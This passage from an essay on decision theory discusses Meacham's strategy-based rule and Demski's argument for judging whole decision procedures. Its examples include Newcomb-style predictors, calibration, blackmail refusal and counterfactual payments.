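where $iu(w_i)$ is the utility that the agent initially gave to the possible world $w_i$, and $ic(w_i:CS)$ is its initial probability for that world on the supposition that it follows the strategy. The agent finds the best strategy and does what the strategy prescribes for its present situation. It needs no willpower and need not have made any plan. The supposition can be evidential or causal. If a predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the causal version still recommends both boxes.

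Some critics ask why anyone should act on initial beliefs when better ones are available. Meacham replies that a strategy already accounts for what the agent has learned, because it can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. He adds that the critics assume that being reasonable means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, which is the point at issue. He is less comfortable about which beliefs count as initial. An agent's beliefs as an infant seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the beliefs it ought to have without any evidence. His rule therefore shares UDT's difficulty over how to choose a prior.

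Meacham's rule can also be dangerous for someone who won't carry out the whole strategy. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go. A sophisticated agent would stay at home. A programmer doesn't have this problem if she can rely on the program to carry out every step.

### Testing a whole decision procedure

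Demski's defence of judging agents by their policies starts from the claim, made in his reply to MacAskill, that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it. MacAskill's story implies that the left box could have been empty, so Demski thinks that possibility should count, at its initial probability.

In 2026, Demski turned this into a general argument. Philosophers usually describe a problem by what an agent believes and wants at one moment and which actions are open to it. Demski calls this a decision-point and thinks it is a suitable description for giving advice. A decision procedure assigns an action to every decision-point. Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole procedure as input and returns a utility and a record of what happened. The function may involve chance. It can check what the procedure would do at as many decision-points as necessary,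 but it can't read the procedure's code.

1. The predictor asks the procedure what it does on seeing a full large box.
2. If the answer is "take one box", she fills the large box. She makes the opposite choice by mistake one time in a hundred.
3. The procedure sees what is really in the boxes and chooses.
4. The function returns the winnings and the record.

With this function, CDT and EDT again earn far less on average than a procedure that takes one box if the large one is full. Under this definition, no one can punish a procedure just for being FDT, because the function depends only on what a procedure does.

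Demski also requires a problem to be "calibrated", meaning that the agent's beliefs must match what happens when its procedure faces the problem. The parasite and kitten example fails this test for CDT. The agent believes that carriers are more likely than other people to pet the kitten, but a CDT agent pets it whether or not it is a carrier. If it knows that it follows CDT, it can't believe that this pattern applies to it. Demski argues that it is unfair to give a procedure false beliefs and then blame it for acting on them. A procedure often deserves credit for being unable to get into a bad situation. For example, a procedure that refuses blackmail never faces a threat from an infallible blackmailer.

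The result depends on what calibration covers. Under the looser version, the predictor may ask what the procedure would do on seeing a full box even if the box will be empty. UDT is then optimal if it has the right prior. Under a stricter version, an agent that seems to see a full box must know how likely it is to be in the predictor's imagination. An agent that updates can then do well too, for the same reason that a CDT program takes one box when it might be a simulation. Demski leans towards the looser version because it seems more general, but he allows that the two may be equally general.

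He also admits that UDT needs a prior, whereas agents using CDT or EDT choose from the beliefs they have at the decision-point, though CDT also needs causal information. A decision problem doesn't supply a prior, so someone has to build it into the procedure. UDT therefore provides a best procedure for each problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. If agents sometimes meet Newcomb's problem and sometimes the Revenge, for example, the best procedure depends on how often each comes up.

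### One agent, or several with different interests?

Demski also gives an argument that doesn't rely on scoring procedures. He says that something is an agent because its parts serve related purposes, as an animal's skin, teeth and heart do. An agent's decisions at different moments are parts in the same sense, so good advice for one decision should not put it in conflict with the others. One way to define this conflict precisely is that a different procedure would be better for some of the agent's decision-points and worse for none.

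The principle is most convincing when all the decisions contribute to one outcome. The absent-minded driver makes a single trip, and its payoff belongs equally to him at the first exit and at the second. The same is true of Eve and of the program that chose L at both stages. If they fail to follow the best policy, nobody benefits, at any time or in any possible world. The case for calling such an agent defective is strong if it could have seen this and changed course, but weaker if, as Aumann and his co-authors say of the driver, it controls only its present act.

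After a coin toss, it is harder to say whether the agents share a purpose, because the agent that sees tails can help only an agent that would have seen heads. Demski accepts that an agent may refuse to pay because it wants money in the real world rather than in some other one. He would then treat the coin's result as part of what the agent cares about, so that its decisions after heads and after tails serve partly different ends, and refusing would no longer be a conflict within one agent. A causal theorist can say more simply that the programmer and the program both want real money, and that the programmer recommended paying only because she didn't yet know how the coin would land.

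They also disagree about whom a decision theory is for. On Demski's reading, Lewis wanted one that could advise people who are slightly irrational or don't know themselves well. Such a person may face a situation that a perfect follower of the theory would never face, and telling her so doesn't help her. A designer has no reason to build such flaws into a machine, so can ignore those situations. But this justifies a policy of refusing blackmail only if blackmailers never misjudge who will refuse. If they are wrong 5 per cent of the time, some people who refuse will receive threats and have accurate beliefs about them. Whether those people should still refuse depends on how much weight to give the threats that never came.

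In an example from the discussion of *On Functional Decision Theory*, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying, she worked out whether FDT would tell him to return the $9. She found that it would, which amused her, and otherwise she would have paid him only $10. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the money and keeps $11, which is $1 more than he would have had if FDT had told him to refuse. But on Friday he already has the $20, and returning $9 can't change what Alice paid him on Monday.

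MacAskill doesn't think doing well in worlds one isn't in is a compelling standard, and by his principle Fred should keep the $20. On Demski's approach, the other payment Alice might have made on Monday still counts, because the story says how she would have acted. The two can agree on every payment she made or would have made and still disagree about whether the $10 she didn't pay is a reason for Fred to give back $9.
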